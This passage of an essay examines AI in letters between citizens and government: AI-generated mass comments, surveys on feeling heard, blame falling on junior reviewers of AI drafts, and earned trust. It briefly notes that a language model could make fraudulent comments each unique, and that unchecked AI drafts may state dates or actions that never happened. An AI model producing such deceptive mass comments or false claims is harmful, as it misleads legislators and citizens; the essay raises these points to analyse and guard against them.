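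Fake mail to government is not new, but AI makes it harder to detect. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, one college student used a script to submit seven million, and an organised campaign on the other side produced more than eight million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A language model could make every comment different. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings and give less weight to the volume of mail. That would be sensible even without AI, since Neblo estimates that only about one in seven Americans contacts a member of Congress in a given year, and those who do are more educated than average.

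All this affects letters of opinion much more than requests for help. When a thousand people write to oppose a bill, their number and effort are a large part of the message. But if Ms Doyle uses ChatGPT to explain that £4,000 of her savings belongs to her mother, a bank statement can show whether that is true. AI may also help her, since the civil servants in Zhang and Nie's study found rewritten messages clearer and easier to answer.

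She could still lose something if softer language makes a desperate message look routine. Zhang and Nie found no significant fall in perceived urgency, but they tested citizens' messages and officials' answers separately, so nobody rated an exchange in which a model had reworked both.

*Arguing with the Machine*, an essay written from a legislator's point of view, describes such an exchange. The legislator gradually realises that the arguments come from a language model, with the constituent as its "middleman". The essay warns that legislators who take their mail seriously are the most vulnerable. Lindsey Toussaint's complaint about her ChatGPT reply is the same one in reverse, since in both cases a person spent time on someone who may not have spent any in return. An office could have AI answer letters that look AI-written, but it would then sometimes reply automatically to someone like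 Toussaint, who had planned every sentence herself.

### Does knowing about AI make people feel less heard?

The closest evidence comes from a June 2023 survey of American adults, described by Schiff and Schiff in *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy*. Some respondents saw a message to a state legislator about school funding and were told that ChatGPT had written it, while others saw the same message without being told. Those who knew were more supportive of using AI to contact politicians, but no more inclined to do so themselves. Half of all respondents had never contacted an elected representative, and an easier way to write evidently did not change their minds.

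The researchers warned another group that a flood of AI messages could make politicians doubt whether a real person had written to them. This group expected legislators to pay less attention to email and thought email less effective at changing policy, but still supported AI use. Schiff and Schiff suggest that people may expect the technology to improve or see no better alternative.

The warning strongly implied that politicians might become suspicious, so it isn't surprising that people then expected less attention from them. It also concerned AI in letters from citizens. A citizen who learns that a legislator's office uses AI to reply has a different reason to feel ignored, which the survey didn't test.

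In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) planned a larger study that would tell a random selection of Americans how people can use AI in political messages, then ask whether they felt that their representatives valued what they wrote and whether they intended to write. The published plan contains no results. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists conference papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025 but no journal article. Widespread AI use plausibly makes people expect less attention to their letters, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is or whether it keeps them from writing.

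### Who takes the blame for a wrong letter

A government also needs to hold the right people responsible when a letter is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this can fail in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

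One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots made fatal mistakes while flying by hand. Public accounts focused more on those mistakes than on the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude and then required them to do it in an emergency.

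A junior reviewer can end up in a similar position. Suppose Priya Nair must clear 60 AI drafts in a seven-hour shift. That gives her seven minutes per letter, when a full check takes ten. If 5% of the drafts contain a consequential error and she catches 60% of those, about 264 letters with consequential errors will go out under her name in a year of 220 working days.

When a claimant loses a payment and complains, the investigator finds a wrong date in one letter that anyone could have looked up, so Priya appears careless. The file doesn't show the 396 errors she caught that year, or who decided she should clear 60 letters a day. She had the authority to reject the draft but not the time to find the error, so she lacked one of the conditions for effective oversight.

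Reviewers sometimes deserve the blame. If Priya had 15 minutes a letter and approved them unread, it would be fair to hold her responsible. The tax caseworkers in the HMRC dispute, if the unnamed sources are right, chose to use tools their employer hadn't approved. Whether a reviewer is to blame for missing an error depends on whether a careful person in the same job, with the same time and documents, would have caught it. An office can find out by planting test errors. If its reviewers normally miss 40% of errors of that kind, a single miss is little evidence of negligence.

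Blaming Priya also does little to help the next claimant. The office can discipline her, apologise and close the complaint while the tool goes on producing the same wrong date. This is a problem for the advice to put a named official on each letter, because the office can then blame the official Ms Doyle is meant to call. An office can avoid this by naming Priya as the contact and making a senior manager answerable for the overall error rate, since the manager can change the quota or withdraw the tool.

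### Earned and unearned trust

Trust in a letter is earned if the things that lead the reader to trust it really happened. One test is whether Ms Doyle would trust the letter as much if she had watched the office produce it. Toussaint's anger at her representative softened when she learned more about why and how he used ChatGPT, so at least some of her first reaction to his letter may have been justified.

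| What the letter tells Ms Doyle | What must be true for her trust to be earned |
|---|---|
| "I have read your letter about your mother's savings" | The official who signed it read hers, and not just the draft reply |
| "Your last day to appeal is 2 April" | Someone checked the date against the decision of 3 March |
| "I have told our policy team about this problem" | Someone on that team received it |
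| "Call me if anything here is wrong" | The person who answers can get a mistake corrected |

A model can write all four sentences in a second, and none of them depends on who chose the words. A kind tone matters less, because Ms Doyle may well make plans based on a date or a promise, but is unlikely to do so because the letter says "I am sorry to hear this".

An office doesn't earn trust through accuracy alone. If an AI draft that nobody read gives Ms Doyle the right date, she has been lucky, and the same process may give the next person a wrong one. An office that checks carefully will still make some mistakes, but it can deserve her trust if it finds and corrects them. Abiri wants a second look to be able to fix the rule as well as the individual outcome. In Ms Doyle's case, someone would reconsider her refusal and also find out why the tool misquotes rule 12.

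Even a perfect letter can add only so much to an institution's legitimacy. Abiri gives the example of social media, which gave people far more ways to speak and be heard, yet left many asking why a few companies should set the rules. Similarly, a citizen can get a prompt, accurate answer from a department and still think it has no right to decide the matter. Explaining the decision may help, since Neblo told Congress that people who still disagree with a decision trust members more when those members explain their actions. A model can help state the reasons clearly, but any trust gained is unearned if the model made them up.

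An office can check some of this from its own records. It could take 100 recent letters, mark every sentence that describes something the office did, and look for evidence that it happened. If 40 of the letters say the office has passed the recipient's comments to the policy team, but the team can find comments from only six of those people, the other 34 may be trusting the office for something it never did.
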